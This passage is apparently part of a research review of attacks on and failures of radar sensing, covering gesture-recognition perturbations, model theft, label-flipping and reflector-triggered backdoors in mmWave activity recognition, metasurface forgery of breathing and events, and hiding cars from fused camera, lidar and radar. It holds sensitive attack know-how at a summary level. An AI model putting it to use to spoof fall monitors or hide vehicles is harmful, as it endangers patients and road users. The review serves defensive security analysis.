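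The padding attack also required larger changes than most of the others. The researchers argue that the changes are hard to notice because they are spread over many frames, but they underestimate the change in each frame. They measure size by the square root of the summed squares, and divide a total of 3.45 by 30 frames to get 0.115 per frame. They should have divided by the square root of 30 for this measure, which gives 0.63, more than five times as much. This matters little in a home, because nobody looks at the frames.

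#### What the network relied on

To find which frames mattered most, the researchers replaced one frame at a time with the neutral frame and recorded how much the network's score for the correct gesture fell. The most important frames were mainly those containing the gesture, and one of the two attack methods had made its largest changes in them. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed to a network's answer, identified the same frames. That attack therefore mostly altered evidence that the network used. The padding results show that large enough changes to frames without a gesture could also affect the network's answer.

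An outsider without access to the data link or the device could in principle use only one of the study's three entry points, the stage where the radar generates its frames, by transmitting a signal or placing a reflector. The experiments changed frames after the radar had generated them, so they didn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

### What a copied model is worth

The same table indicates how much stealing a model helps an attacker. Attack success rates ranged from 18% to 79% without a copy of the target model and were close to 100% with one. An attacker can buy a product, try to extract the model from its memory and prepare the attack at home. If the manufacturer installs the same model in every unit, one successful extraction exposes them all.

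Even without extracting the model, an attacker may be able to guess its design. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, point out that many operators support open-source software, that only a few designs are in common use, and that intercepted signals could reveal more. In the Ghent results, knowing the small network's design helped an attacker more than having its training data.

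A stolen model harms nobody until the attacker also finds a way to change the input in someone's home. Someone who can handle the device, such as a visitor or the seller of a used unit, could more simply replace the model with one that never reports a fall, or one that ignores falls in part of the room. The device would otherwise behave normally, so the family might discover the change only after an accident. Routine tests with a simulated fall would catch a model that never reports falls but could miss one that ignores them in only part of the room.

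### One disturbance for many recordings

An attacker who computes a new disturbance for every movement must know the movement in advance or react within a fraction of a second. In 2023, Xie and colleagues published a universal attack on radar activity recognition, in which a single prepared disturbance works on many recordings. Bi and colleagues classify it as a digital attack. They write that creating adversarial radio signals that deceive these systems is a significant challenge that researchers had not yet addressed.

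A study of Wi-Fi sensing suggests that physical limits can make attacks much less successful. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal disturbances with a tenth of the signal's power on two collections of recordings. Restricting the disturbances to realistic ones reduced the average success rate against activity recognition from 59.1% to 30.3% on one collection and from 72.3% to 20.5% on the other. Results differed widely between networks. The attacks rarely worked against networks that identify people, with average success rates of 0.4% and 5.5% across both conditions.

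Attacks can succeed more often if the attacker controls the transmitter. In *Practical adversarial attack on WiFi sensing*, researchers made small changes to a Wi-Fi transmitter's packets, which altered what the receiver measured. In tests with 35 participants over three months, the attack succeeded in 90.47% of cases against activity recognition and 83.83% against a system that verifies users. The attack was carried out over the air, but it has no direct equivalent for radar because a radar transmits its own signal, so an attacker would have to take control of the radar itself.

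### Poisoned training data

Developers need radar recordings of many people in many rooms to train their models, and few can collect these alone. They may hire helpers, use public collections or have another company do the training, and each of these gives someone else a chance to poison the training data.

Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, studied the simplest form, in which the attacker changes only the labels. It appeared at a conference in May 2024 and as a preprint in August 2026. The researchers made 10,650 radar recordings of 25 volunteers performing six hand movements. With correct labels, their basic system recognised 96.43% of movements.

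False labels are hard to spot in radar data. Anyone can notice a photograph of a cat labelled as a dog, but a person cannot easily tell a radar map of a push from one of a pull. Researchers tested random label changes, label swaps between movements that follow different paths, and label swaps between movements that follow the same path in opposite directions, such as push and pull. The similarity of the paths greatly affected the damage. An attacker can also swap equal numbers of labels each way, so that the total for each label stays the same and a simple count does not reveal the swap.

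Singha and colleagues defend against these attacks by comparing each recording with the 250 most similar ones and taking the most common label among them. They report that this works, but it depends on most of the similar recordings having correct labels. An attacker who supplied nearly all the examples of a rare event, such as falls by elderly people, might defeat it.

Bi and colleagues studied a more selective attack, called a backdoor. The attacker contributes training recordings of a person with a small metal reflector, each labelled with the wrong movement, and the network learns to associate the reflector with that label. When the attacker later wears a similar reflector, which can be under clothing, the network classifies the attacker's movement as the one on the label. The attack works without electronics in the reflector or access to the computer that runs the system. The network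 works normally when the reflector is absent, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

This is close to a possibility that the Ghent group had left for later work, that a person carrying reflective material could deceive the network. Bi and colleagues report a high success rate on their prototype, a 76 to 81 GHz FMCW radar. They collected its training data from three people making six hand movements in a dormitory hallway. These results show that the attack can work physically, but not that it would hide a burglar walking through a house. The attacker also has to contribute training data long before using the reflector, which suits an insider or a well-prepared group better than an opportunist.

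### Imitated breathing and hidden intruders

A radar measures breathing from the phase of the echo, a single value that rises and falls a few times a minute. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a chest movement of 1 millimetre shifts the phase by 180 degrees. Any object that moves back and forth in the same way, at about the same distance, can produce a similar signal.

In 2026, Guo, Wei and colleagues attacked chest-vibration sensing by moving an object with a mechanical actuator. Kortz and colleagues cite the work as an example of faking vital signs. Because the object really moves, the measured distance and phase agree without any electronic timing. This avoids most of the difficulties of spoofing a car's radar with false chirps.

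Regular signals are probably the easiest to imitate. *VoxAnchor* (2026), which uses radar to check whether speech comes from a real throat, argues that heartbeats are easier to spoof than throat vibrations because a heartbeat repeats, while throat vibrations vary with every speech sound and have to match the audio. The paper uses this comparison to support its own method and doesn't test it, but the reasoning also applies to breathing.

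Kortz and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on intrusion detection in which Akinwale, Gao and colleagues manipulated reflections to get past a millimetre-wave detector. A 2023 attack used a switchable surface to get past Wi-Fi detection in the same way. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* reports that such surfaces can suppress genuine reflections and create ghost targets without transmitting anything. The two recent attacks targeted millimetre-wave sensing, so they are more relevant to small radars than the Wi-Fi experiments.

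### Forged events in Wi-Fi sensing

Kortz and colleagues tried to forge whole events, including walking and clapping, so that every feature of the measurement would look right. They tested the method on Wi-Fi sensing, where one device transmits and another measures how the room changes the signal. The measurement H is a sum:

H = H_room + H_event + H_panel

The first term covers the direct signal and the reflections from walls and furniture. The second, H_event, covers reflections from a moving person. The third, H_panel, comes from the attacker's metasurface, a panel with 256 elements that each switch between two states. Because H_event is zero in a still room, the attacker looks for a sequence of panel states that makes H_panel follow the H_event of a recorded person.

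The panel has 2^256 possible states, too many to try. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how each state affects the measurement, then used it to search for the right sequence. Training from scratch took 30,000 measurements, or about an hour at the laboratory's speed, and a bedroom can easily stay empty for that long. After a small change in the room, fewer than 1,000 new measurements were enough to update the network.

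#### How close the forgeries came

When the panel had to match only one antenna pair at one frequency, the error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with a difference of 0.008% between two measurements of the same unchanged room. RISiren, a 2024 attack that can simulate falls, switches a panel between two states, which leaves the raw signal with a rectangular pattern that does not occur naturally. The new forgeries had no such pattern.

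Matching many values at once was harder. With 16 antenna pairs and 129 frequencies, a single panel state has to produce 2,064 values. In one such test, the error rose to 0.2%, too high to pass as a repeat measurement of the real event. Adding noise to the measurements made the forgeries harder to distinguish from real events, so measurement-level deception worked best against simple or noisy sensors.

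The researchers then attacked three published methods that estimate breathing from Wi-Fi signals. These methods use feedback that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted, so an attacker nearby can read the same data as the victim. The researchers recorded a person breathing 10 times a minute and replayed the pattern with the panel. The three methods gave estimates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute. The result is convincing for this kind of sensing, though the reported test covered only one breathing rate.

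#### What the 58% means

The researchers tested activity recognition with an ordinary Wi-Fi link and a classifier that distinguishes clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It classified 92% of genuine recordings correctly. The attacker could not read the victim's measurements, so they placed an eavesdropping antenna in the room. The classifier assigned 58% of the forged events to the intended activity, against 20% expected by chance. Shuffling the moments within each forgery reduced this to 19.3%, so the classifier was responding to the forged motion and not just to the presence of the panel.

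This network classified 58% of the forgeries as the intended activity, but it could only choose among five activities and could not reject a recording as fake, so that figure doesn't measure how many would pass a check for forgery. The average error across the full Wi-Fi channel was about 3.5% of the signal's energy, far more than in the laboratory test. Many of the misclassified forgeries were labeled "walking", partly because errors in the forged signal looked like fast movement and masked slow activities such as sitting down.

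A 58% success rate per attempt may be enough to cause a false alarm. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would produce the intended output about 93% of the time. But in practice, a forgery that fails once may well fail again for the same reason.

In another test, the attacker had no antenna in the victim's room and practised on a replica of the setup in a different room. Success fell to 34%. Much of the drop occurred before any forgery, because the network recognised only 46.7% of the attacker's genuine recordings from the replica. The network's poor accuracy in a new room therefore gave it some accidental protection, which a product that works well in every home would lose.

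### What would have to hold for radar

The Wi-Fi experiments do not show that the attack would work on a radar, partly because a radar can measure distance much more finely. A Wi-Fi signal 20 MHz wide can separate two reflections only if their paths differ in length by about 15 metres, which is more than most rooms allow, so the Wi-Fi system under attack could not distinguish movement at the panel from movement in the middle of the room. An FMCW radar that sweeps 1.5 GHz can separate objects 10 centimetres apart. The attacker would have to put the panel at the distance where the false event should happen, or forge the distance as well. To fake a fall, the attacker would have to change that distance as the false body moved.

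The attacker would also need another way to learn how the panel affects the measurement. The breathing attack relied on unencrypted Wi-Fi feedback, but a radar doesn't normally broadcast its measurements. The eavesdropping antenna had to be placed at the mirror image of the victim's receiver across the line between the transmitter and the panel. In a small radar, the transmitter and receiver sit side by side, so that position would be against or inside the radar's own housing. The replica is the easiest of these methods to apply to a radar, because anyone can buy the same model.

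But the replica would have to be more accurate. The Wi-Fi signal's wavelength was about 54 millimetres, roughly 14 times that of a 77 GHz radar, so the same error in placing the panel would disturb the radar's phase 14 times as much. The attacker would need a panel built for the radar's frequency band, since the one in the study works only around 5 GHz. The panel would also have to switch at least as often as the radar takes measurements. With 60 microseconds between chirps, that is nearly 17,000 times a second, although a radar that tracks only breathing can measure far less often.

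Breathing is probably the easiest event to fake on a radar. The chest moves by about a centimetre at a nearly constant distance from the radar, so the attacker doesn't have to fake a person moving across the room. The attack also needs the room to be still, as it is when a patient has stopped breathing.

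## Do cameras and tracking absorb a radar attack?

A car that combines radar with cameras and tracks objects over time can withstand many radar attacks, especially brief ones. In a 2026 test, corrupting the radar data lowered the accuracy of two object detectors by at most 8%, while strong camera blur lowered it by about 25%. But the corruption did not target a particular car, and in 2024 another team hid a vehicle from a camera, a lidar and a radar at once in 90% of frames. Protection depends on how the car combines its sensors, and a rule that stops a ghost target can also help hide a real vehicle.

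### Where the sensors meet

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sensor fusion. In early fusion, one network receives raw or lightly processed data from the camera and the radar. In mid-level fusion, separate networks extract features from the image and the radar points, and a later stage merges the features. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then combines the results, such as two lists of detected objects.

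Late fusion needs a rule for matching the two lists. In the version Khan and colleagues describe, two detections count as one object if their boxes overlap by more than a set fraction. The system also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects, and that rule largely determines which attacks work.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a real car in 2% of frames and report a false one in 1%, independently. If the system accepts a report from either sensor, it misses the car in only 0.04% of frames but reports a false one in about 2%. If the system requires reports from both, it reports a false car in at most 0.01% of frames but misses the real one in about 4%. An attacker who controls only the radar can create a false car under the first rule and hide a real one under the second.

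Early and mid-level fusion have no such written rule. The network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, so engineers have to measure the balance by experiment.

### How radar points lose their influence

Radar point clouds are sparse. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *CRN* that nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, typically has about one radar point for every 180 lidar points. Camera-radar detectors therefore tend to use the camera image as their basis.

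Zhou and colleagues describe how combining radar with a camera limits false radar data. The detector commonly uses the image to propose objects first and keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes a ghost in an empty lane, but it also removes a correct radar measurement of a car that the camera missed. The detector then gives each remaining point a learned confidence weight, so doubtful points count for less. Some designs can fall back on the camera almost entirely.

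The CRN detector uses radar earlier, to help place image features on a top-down map of the scene, because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. It then merges this map with radar features, using weights that vary by location. A false radar distance can therefore misplace an object that the camera detected correctly.

### Five models with damaged data

Zhou and colleagues tested five published models on nuScenes. CRN and RADIANT detect objects, while the other three estimate the distance to each part of the image. All five use mid-level or late fusion, because the researchers found no early-fusion models with public code.

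The researchers edited recorded data in software, corrupting the data from one sensor at a time. The eight camera attacks were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a distortion that imitates an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar attacks gave points a wrong distance, added ghost points or deleted real ones.

The main measure for the detectors was mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. CRN's mAP fell from 0.575 to 0.530 when radar distances were wrong by 200%, and to 0.559 when 70% of the radar points were removed. Strong vertical blur in the camera images lowered it from 0.473 to 0.354.

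The undamaged scores differ, probably because the radar and camera tests used different versions of the model or different recordings. The radar baseline of 0.575 matches the test score CRN's developers published in 2023. Only the relative drops can be compared, and only if both versions respond alike.

| Damage to the data | Change in CRN's mAP | Change in RADIANT's mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −7.8% | −3.9% |
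| Ghost points added, equal to 50% of the real ones | −6.6% | −2.1% |
| 70% of radar points removed | −2.8% | −2.6% |
| Mild vertical camera blur | −14.0% | −20.1% |
| Strong vertical camera blur | −25.1% | −25.1% |
| Strong lens distortion | −22.6% | −25.6% |

The distance-estimating models were more sensitive to both sensors. Wrong radar distances raised their average error by 13% to 21%, and strong vertical blur multiplied it by two to five.

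The gap between the sensors may be larger than the table shows. Zhou and colleagues say they altered the images from the front camera, and nuScenes has six cameras. At full strength, six of the eight camera attacks left CRN with almost the same mAP, between 0.352 and 0.358, probably because the front camera no longer contributed anything and the remaining score came from the other cameras and the radar. If so, the 25% fall came from losing one camera out of six.

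### Why the radar damage did so little

None of the radar changes exploited a weakness in the models. The researchers assumed a black-box attacker who wants to make the output worse in general, and they did not search for the most harmful set of points. Such a search can make an attack much more effective. In Guesmi and Alouani's experiment with a radar classifier, noise computed to cause errors produced about three times as many as random noise of the same size.

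The score also averages over every object in the test, while an attacker may need to hide only one. Suppose a car produces five radar points. If 70% of all points vanish at random, the car loses all five about 17% of the time. An attacker who removes exactly those five hides the car from the radar every time but hardly changes the average score.

Training may explain part of CRN's resistance to missing points. Its developers randomly deleted radar points and whole radar sweeps during training, so the network had already learned to handle conditions like those in the removal test. *CramNet* (2022) reported a similar benefit for another camera-radar detector, whose accuracy on corrupted data improved by 2 to 10 percentage points when one sensor's data was occasionally blanked out during training. Such training prepares a network for lost data, but not necessarily for false data that looks plausible.

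Adding 10% ghost points slightly raised the mAP of both detectors; CRN's rose from 0.575 to 0.582. False points should not improve a detector, so a change of 1% or 2% in either direction may be little more than noise.

#### Do the models simply ignore radar?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' dependence on the camera. A radar attack can't do much harm to a model that barely uses radar, but such a model also gets little help from radar when the camera fails. This explanation fits only part of the evidence on CRN.

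Kim and colleagues, who developed CRN, switched off whole sensors and measured the detection score for cars only. The score was 0.688 with all sensors working, 0.438 without radar and 0.128 without cameras. That is a 36% drop from losing radar, compared with 2.8% in the 2026 removal test, although the two tests used different settings. CRN does make real use of radar, and the 30% of radar points left in the removal test apparently supplied most of the benefit.

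The cameras still mattered much more than the radar. Without them, CRN scored less than half the 0.306 reached by a simple detector designed for radar alone. The radar data contained enough information to find more cars, but CRN, trained mostly with working cameras, could not use it.

Radar matters more in the dark. On night recordings, CRN's mAP over all object types was 0.304, about 80% higher than a camera-only detector's 0.168. By day, it was 0.551, about 40% higher than the camera-only detector's 0.393. A radar attack might therefore do more damage at night, but Zhou and colleagues averaged over their test recordings, which would hide such a difference.

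### Designs that depend on radar

Other fusion systems depend on radar more heavily than CRN does. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked each sensor in seven systems separately and measured how much each attack changed the system's confidence that a vehicle was present. They scaled each system's results to add up to 1.

| System | How it combines sensors | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
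| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WBFusion | Late fusion of detections | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Merged features | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| Radarnet | Merged features | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Merged features | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | Merged features | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| HD-FPNet | One sensor guides the others | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| RRPN | One sensor guides the other | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |

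RRPN's result makes sense because the network uses radar detections to choose which regions of the image to examine. If the radar misses a car, the network may never examine the part of the image that shows it, even if the camera works perfectly. CRFNet uses the same two sensors but depends mostly on the camera.

These shares describe vulnerability to only one type of concealment attack and don't cover ghosts. A weak attack on a sensor would also make that sensor look unimportant. Even so, the shares are good evidence that the small radar effects in the 2026 study do not apply to every camera-radar system.

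### Getting past fusion with one sensor

Fusion protects a car if the sensor that isn't under attack can correct the one that is. In most systems in the table, one sensor dominates, and an attacker may need to deceive only that one. Sometimes deceiving just the less important sensor is also enough.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six models that combine cameras with lidar by altering only the camera image. Lidar normally matters more in such models because it measures the shape and position of objects directly. With full knowledge of each model, the researchers designed printed patterns that lowered the detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. On two models, a pattern on the road or another background surface also disrupted the detection of nearby objects, reducing mean average precision (mAP) from 0.824 to 0.353. In one example,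 a road pattern disrupted one model but not another, so success depended on the model's design.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hiding a car from a fusion model by adding false lidar points above it, without changing the image. In both cases, false data from one sensor corrupted the merged features, and data from the other sensor did not correct the error.

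The frustum attack, a form of lidar spoofing that Pajic and others published in 2022, poses a more specific danger for radar. A frustum is the widening region of space behind a box drawn on a camera image. False lidar points that an attacker puts inside it at the wrong distance still line up with the object in the image. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, this consistency lets the attack get past existing defences against lidar spoofing.

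In the best-supported radar attack, the ghost appears in the same direction as the attacker's car but closer. A camera would show a real car in that direction, so a system that matches detections by direction could accept the ghost as a correction to the car's distance. Comparing the radar's distance with the car's apparent size might detect the ghost, since a car looks much larger at 15 metres than at 35. This suggests that a camera offers less protection against this ghost than against one in an empty lane, but that remains an inference because Vennam's team tested a radar on its own.

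### Deceiving every sensor at once

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) presented a printed object whose shape hid it from both a camera and a lidar. This challenges the usual argument for sensor fusion, which depends on an attacker being unable to deceive all the sensors at once. *Navigating Threats* also reports a study in which attacking the camera and lidar together worked better than attacking either one.

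Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to radar in 2024. Their small panels deflected the radar signal away from the receiver, carried a coloured pattern that caused errors in the camera's network, and were positioned to disturb the lidar's points. The radar used conventional threshold processing rather than a learned detector like the one the same group had attacked in TileMask. Two drones held the panels near a parked car while a test vehicle approached from 30 metres to 5 metres.

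Before the attack, each sensor detected the car in at least 97% of 343 frames. During the attack, across 351 frames, the lidar detected it in 4%, the camera in 7% and the radar in none. At least one sensor detected the car in 10% of frames. The result was similar when the researchers disguised the panels as advertising on the car. These results also weaken the case for replacing a learned radar detector with a conventional one, since the conventional detector failed completely here.

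Fusion did help against an earlier attack on cameras and lidar. In simulated scenes, the attack hid the target vehicle from the camera in 99% of cases and from the lidar in about half, but it did not affect the radar, so the complete system still detected the vehicle every time. A rule that accepts any sensor's detection is strong protection against concealment as long as one sensor keeps working.

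The attacker in the 2024 study knew the fusion system in full and could model the chosen stretch of road beforehand. In 100 simulated scenes, carefully placed panels succeeded in 94% of frames, compared with 1% for randomly placed panels. The attack is credible against a chosen target at a chosen place, but the results are weak evidence of danger from stray objects or a casual attacker.

### What a tracker lets through

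A tracker usually confirms an object only after several detections, so that the car doesn't brake for brief false alarms. Zhu and colleagues note that the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware both use such a rule.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a tracker confirms an object after three detections in five frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. If the detector reports the object in a share p of frames, the probability of confirmation is

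P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Object | Frames with a detection | Windows of five that confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary real car | 95% | 99.9% |
| Reliable ghost | 80% | 94% |
| Occasional ghost | 30% | 16% |
| Real car under a concealment attack | 7% | 0.3% |

The rule hardly affects the detection of an ordinary car and removes most occasional ghosts. But when an attack hides a real car in 93% of frames, as in the TileMask experiment, the rule discards nearly all the remaining detections. Requiring more detections would suppress more ghosts but make real cars even easier to hide.

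The rule also helps a reliable ghost persist, because the tracker doesn't need consecutive detections. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

Even an occasional ghost has many chances to be confirmed. With a measurement every 50 milliseconds, two seconds contain eight separate windows of five frames. The probability that at least one window confirms the ghost is about 76%, compared with 2.4% for the hidden car.

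Real frames are not independent, which changes the numbers considerably. If the frames in each window were perfectly correlated, so that a window contained either five detections or none, the tracker would confirm the occasional ghost in 30% of windows and the hidden car in 7%. Vennam's false readings lasted about 20 seconds, so a tracker would have been unlikely to reject them as a brief error.

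Once a tracker has confirmed an object, it can predict the object's path through a short gap in detections, so an attacker has to keep the object hidden for longer than the tracker will wait. Concealment is therefore easier if it starts before the car first detects the object. Attackers can also target the tracker itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2020 attack that caused lasting tracking failures by disturbing only a few camera frames. If a few false positions give a tracker the wrong speed for an object, it will then search for that object in the wrong place.

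### From a false track to braking or a collision

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a ghost vehicle can make a car brake suddenly, using lidar spoofing as their example. In the first, the ghost appears so close that the car brakes at once, but current lidar sensors and detectors make it hard to forge an object within 5 metres. In the second, the ghost is farther away, and the car brakes because its prediction software forecasts a collision. This avoids the need to forge a nearby object, but the ghost has to persist over many frames.

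The direct route is easier to start with radar than with lidar, because Vennam's device can make a ghost appear much closer to the victim than the device itself is. With radar, the harder condition is that the false reading has to override the camera. Zhang and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their error graphs but give no measured probability for it. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences, and comments from 15 other researchers led to corrections. This is a careful way to find possible routes, but a carmaker can't use it to estimate how often one would succeed.

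For concealment attacks, there is also evidence of the effect on simulated driving. Zhu and colleagues fed the results of their three-sensor attack into Apollo's planning software. The simulated car stopped 8 metres short of a parked vehicle without the attack, but hit it in both test scenes with the attack.

The detections that remained came too late or too rarely. No sensor detected the car beyond 15 metres. The system detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24% of frames over the last 5 metres of the approach. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from about 45 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. At lower speeds, it could stop in time only if the tracker confirmed the vehicle quickly. Under the illustrative rule, with a detection rate of 24%, the tracker would confirm the vehicle in only about 9% of windows.

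Zhu and colleagues found that detection rates stayed between 7% and 11% when the test vehicle drove at 8 to 32 km/h, and they conclude that speed has little effect on the attack. That is true of detection in single frames, but a faster car passes through the last few metres in fewer frames, so the tracker has fewer chances to confirm the object and the car has less distance left to brake.

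## Are failures without an attacker the larger hazard?

Failures without an attacker are probably the larger hazard at present. In the United States, unwanted automatic braking has led to recalls, crashes and injuries, and none of the five official cases described below was attributed to an attacker. But only one was attributed to the radar, and in none was a learned model shown to be at fault. Estimates of how often learned radar models fail without an attack therefore rest on experiments and simulations.

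### Interference in dense traffic

A chirp from another radar mostly adds noise if it differs from the radar's own chirp, because the two frequencies cross only briefly and the Fourier transform spreads this short burst over many distances. The noise can keep faint echoes out of the point cloud that some networks take as input, and a network that works on the whole map may not have been trained on such noise. A similar chirp can produce a ghost target, because the difference between its frequency and that of the radar's own chirp stays constant, as it does for an echo.

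Some developers use neural networks to clean the received signal. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods perform worse as more radars interfere, because the interference often overlaps the echo in both time and frequency.

Bazzi and colleagues simulated a future in which every vehicle carries radar, using an 8-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction and 60, 150 or 270 vehicles per kilometre. Each vehicle had one front radar or four corner radars. All radars of the same type had the same settings, so one radar's signal could look like another's echo. For each radar, the researchers counted the others whose signals reached its field of view, directly or after one reflection, and were at least as strong as the receiver's own noise. At 150 vehicles per kilometre, a front radar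 could have more than 20 such interferers and almost never had fewer than two.

The simulated front radar sends 2,000 chirps per frame. A frame counts as lost if interference hits at least 5% of its chirps, and the radar "fails" if it loses three frames in a row. That takes about 77 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels just under 3 metres. A tracker could often bridge such a gap, so a failure in this model may have no effect on braking.

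If each radar picks a new random frequency for every frame, the probability of failure with N interferers is

P = [1 − (1 − pq)^N]³

where p is the chance that an interferer's frequencies overlap the radar's own by at least half, and q is the chance that it then hits enough chirps. With the paper's settings for a front radar, q is about 0.91. The value of p depends on how much bandwidth the radars share, and is about 0.11 for 1.5 GHz and 0.05 for 3 GHz. The formula then gives these probabilities of failure:

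| Interfering radars | 1.5 GHz shared | 3 GHz shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 6% |
| 20 | 66% | 24% |

Bazzi and colleagues describe the probability as "well above 50%" for more than 20 interferers and less than 1.5 GHz. Even 1% is high, because a radar that starts a frame every 25.6 milliseconds would then fail about every 2.6 seconds. The probability would have to be below one in a million for the radar to fail only once in an average week of driving, which the researchers put at 8 hours and 22 minutes.

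With enough bandwidth, changing the frequency at every chirp worked much better in the simulation than changing it at every frame. But the formula for this method applies the 5% limit to each interferer separately. With 3 GHz of bandwidth, a single interferer hits fewer than 3% of the chirps on average, so the formula gives almost no lost frames however many interferers there are. Twenty interferers together would hit about a quarter of the chirps, so the simulated benefit is probably too large for dense traffic.

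The results also depend heavily on how much damage a receiver can tolerate. Bazzi and colleagues call the 5% limit pessimistic. When they raised it to 10% with 3 GHz available, interference became negligible for corner radars under every method they tested. Their settings were intended for the future band around 140 GHz, so their probabilities don't describe interference on today's roads.

#### Listening before changing frequency

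*Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested radars that change frequency only when they detect a problem. The team simulated 150 vehicles per kilometre, each with a front radar and four corner radars. They raised the limit for a lost frame to 20% of chirps and again required three lost frames for a failure. Their simulator counts the damaged chirps in each frame directly.

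In collision avoidance, the radar listens between frames and picks a new random frequency if it receives too much interference. In collision detection, it counts damaged chirps while measuring and changes frequency for the next frame if there are too many. For front radars, detection gave the longest time between failures when bandwidth was scarce. Avoidance did better with more bandwidth because it reacts before a frame is lost. Changing frequency at every chirp was best only when bandwidth was very large, and the researchers say this method is still hard to build.

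Corner radars gained less from avoidance, which beat changing frequency at random every frame only when more than 6 GHz of bandwidth was available. Each chirp spans 1.5 GHz, so even 6 GHz has room for only four side by side. Miccoli and colleagues think radars on the market probably keep a fixed frequency, which did worse than either new method. If so, two cars whose radars happen to share a frequency may interfere with each other for as long as they drive close together.

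### Ghosts from multiple reflections

Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and a guardrail runs 4 metres to the right of both vehicles. Part of the signal bounces off the rail on its way to the car or on its way back, but not both. This adds about a metre to the round trip, so the radar measures a ghost target at 30.5 metres. The ghost appears half a metre beyond the car if the signal arrives from the car, or 15 degrees to the right, beyond the rail, if it arrives from the rail. A signal that bounces off the rail both ways produces a ghost at the car's mirror image, 31 metres away.

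Such ghosts move when the real object moves, so they can look plausible over many frames. *RISE* (2025), a method for mapping rooms with one fixed radar, uses the same routes to match a walking person's ghosts to the surfaces that caused them. A home monitor without a map of the room could mistake a ghost for a second person.

One test for ghosts compares the directions in which a signal leaves and returns. These should match for a direct echo and differ if the signal bounced off the guardrail on only one leg of its trip. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) notes that a recent version of this test works less well when signals are weak, and improves its estimates in simulation by adding the pattern that such reflections should produce. The geometry suggests that the test would still miss a mirror image whose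 signal bounced off the rail on both legs, because that signal leaves and returns in the same direction.

Reflections can also hide real vehicles. Zaumseil and colleagues attribute their pre-crash detector's misses at close range mainly to ghost points that overlap the real car. Deleting suspicious points would not necessarily help, because some of them contain information about a real vehicle. *Ghost Points Matter* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic-monitoring radar for tunnels, where reflections cause large position errors and false alarms. The system traces ghost points back along their likely routes and moves them to the vehicle's true position. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, averaged 93.7%. The method relies on the known geometry of a tunnel's ground plane, and a moving car would face less predictable surroundings.

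### Faults in the radar itself

A car radar can work loose, collect dirt or lose a receiving channel without failing completely. In *Rad-R*, Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026) recorded four such faults on a 77 GHz radar mounted behind a car's grille. They shook the sensor, turned it 5 or 10 degrees to the side, covered 30% or 60% of its front with plastic, or blocked 6 or 10 of its 16 receiving antennas with copper tape. Each fault had a mild and a severe version, which they checked with separate instruments.

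The faults change a network's input in different ways. Vibration spreads an object's measured speed over a range of values. A cover weakens echoes, and lost antennas distort the pattern from which the radar calculates direction. Turning the sensor barely changes the range-Doppler map, since distance and speed stay almost the same. But at 50 metres, a 5-degree turn shifts an object's measured position sideways by more than 4 metres, enough to put it in another lane. A network could therefore receive a map that looks normal and still wrongly locate a car on a collision course.

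The researchers trained networks to recognise the faults from nine five-minute recordings. When they trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the rest, the best networks reached a macro-F1 of about 0.99. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the five classes (four faults and a healthy radar), and its maximum is 1. When they instead trained on one severity of each fault and tested on the other, so that the faults in the test came from recordings not used in training, the best network scored 0.663 and a standard image network scored 0.628.

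That best network recognised these shares of the faulty frames:

| Fault | Correctly recognised |
| --- | --- |
| Blocked receiving antennas | 94.7% |
| Vibration | 91.7% |
| Turned sensor | 72.5% |
| Covered front | 56.8% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test data. A closely related evaluation that didn't do this gave 0.601. Part of the drop between recordings seems to come from details such as constant phase offsets, which identify a recording rather than a fault.

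Nobody has tested whether the results hold across recording sessions. All nine recordings come from one radar on one day in May 2026, and only one was made while the radar was healthy. They are therefore not enough to estimate how often a healthy radar in another car would set off a false warning. Mallick and colleagues also measured how well a network diagnoses the fault, not how many pedestrians or vehicles an object detector would miss because of it.

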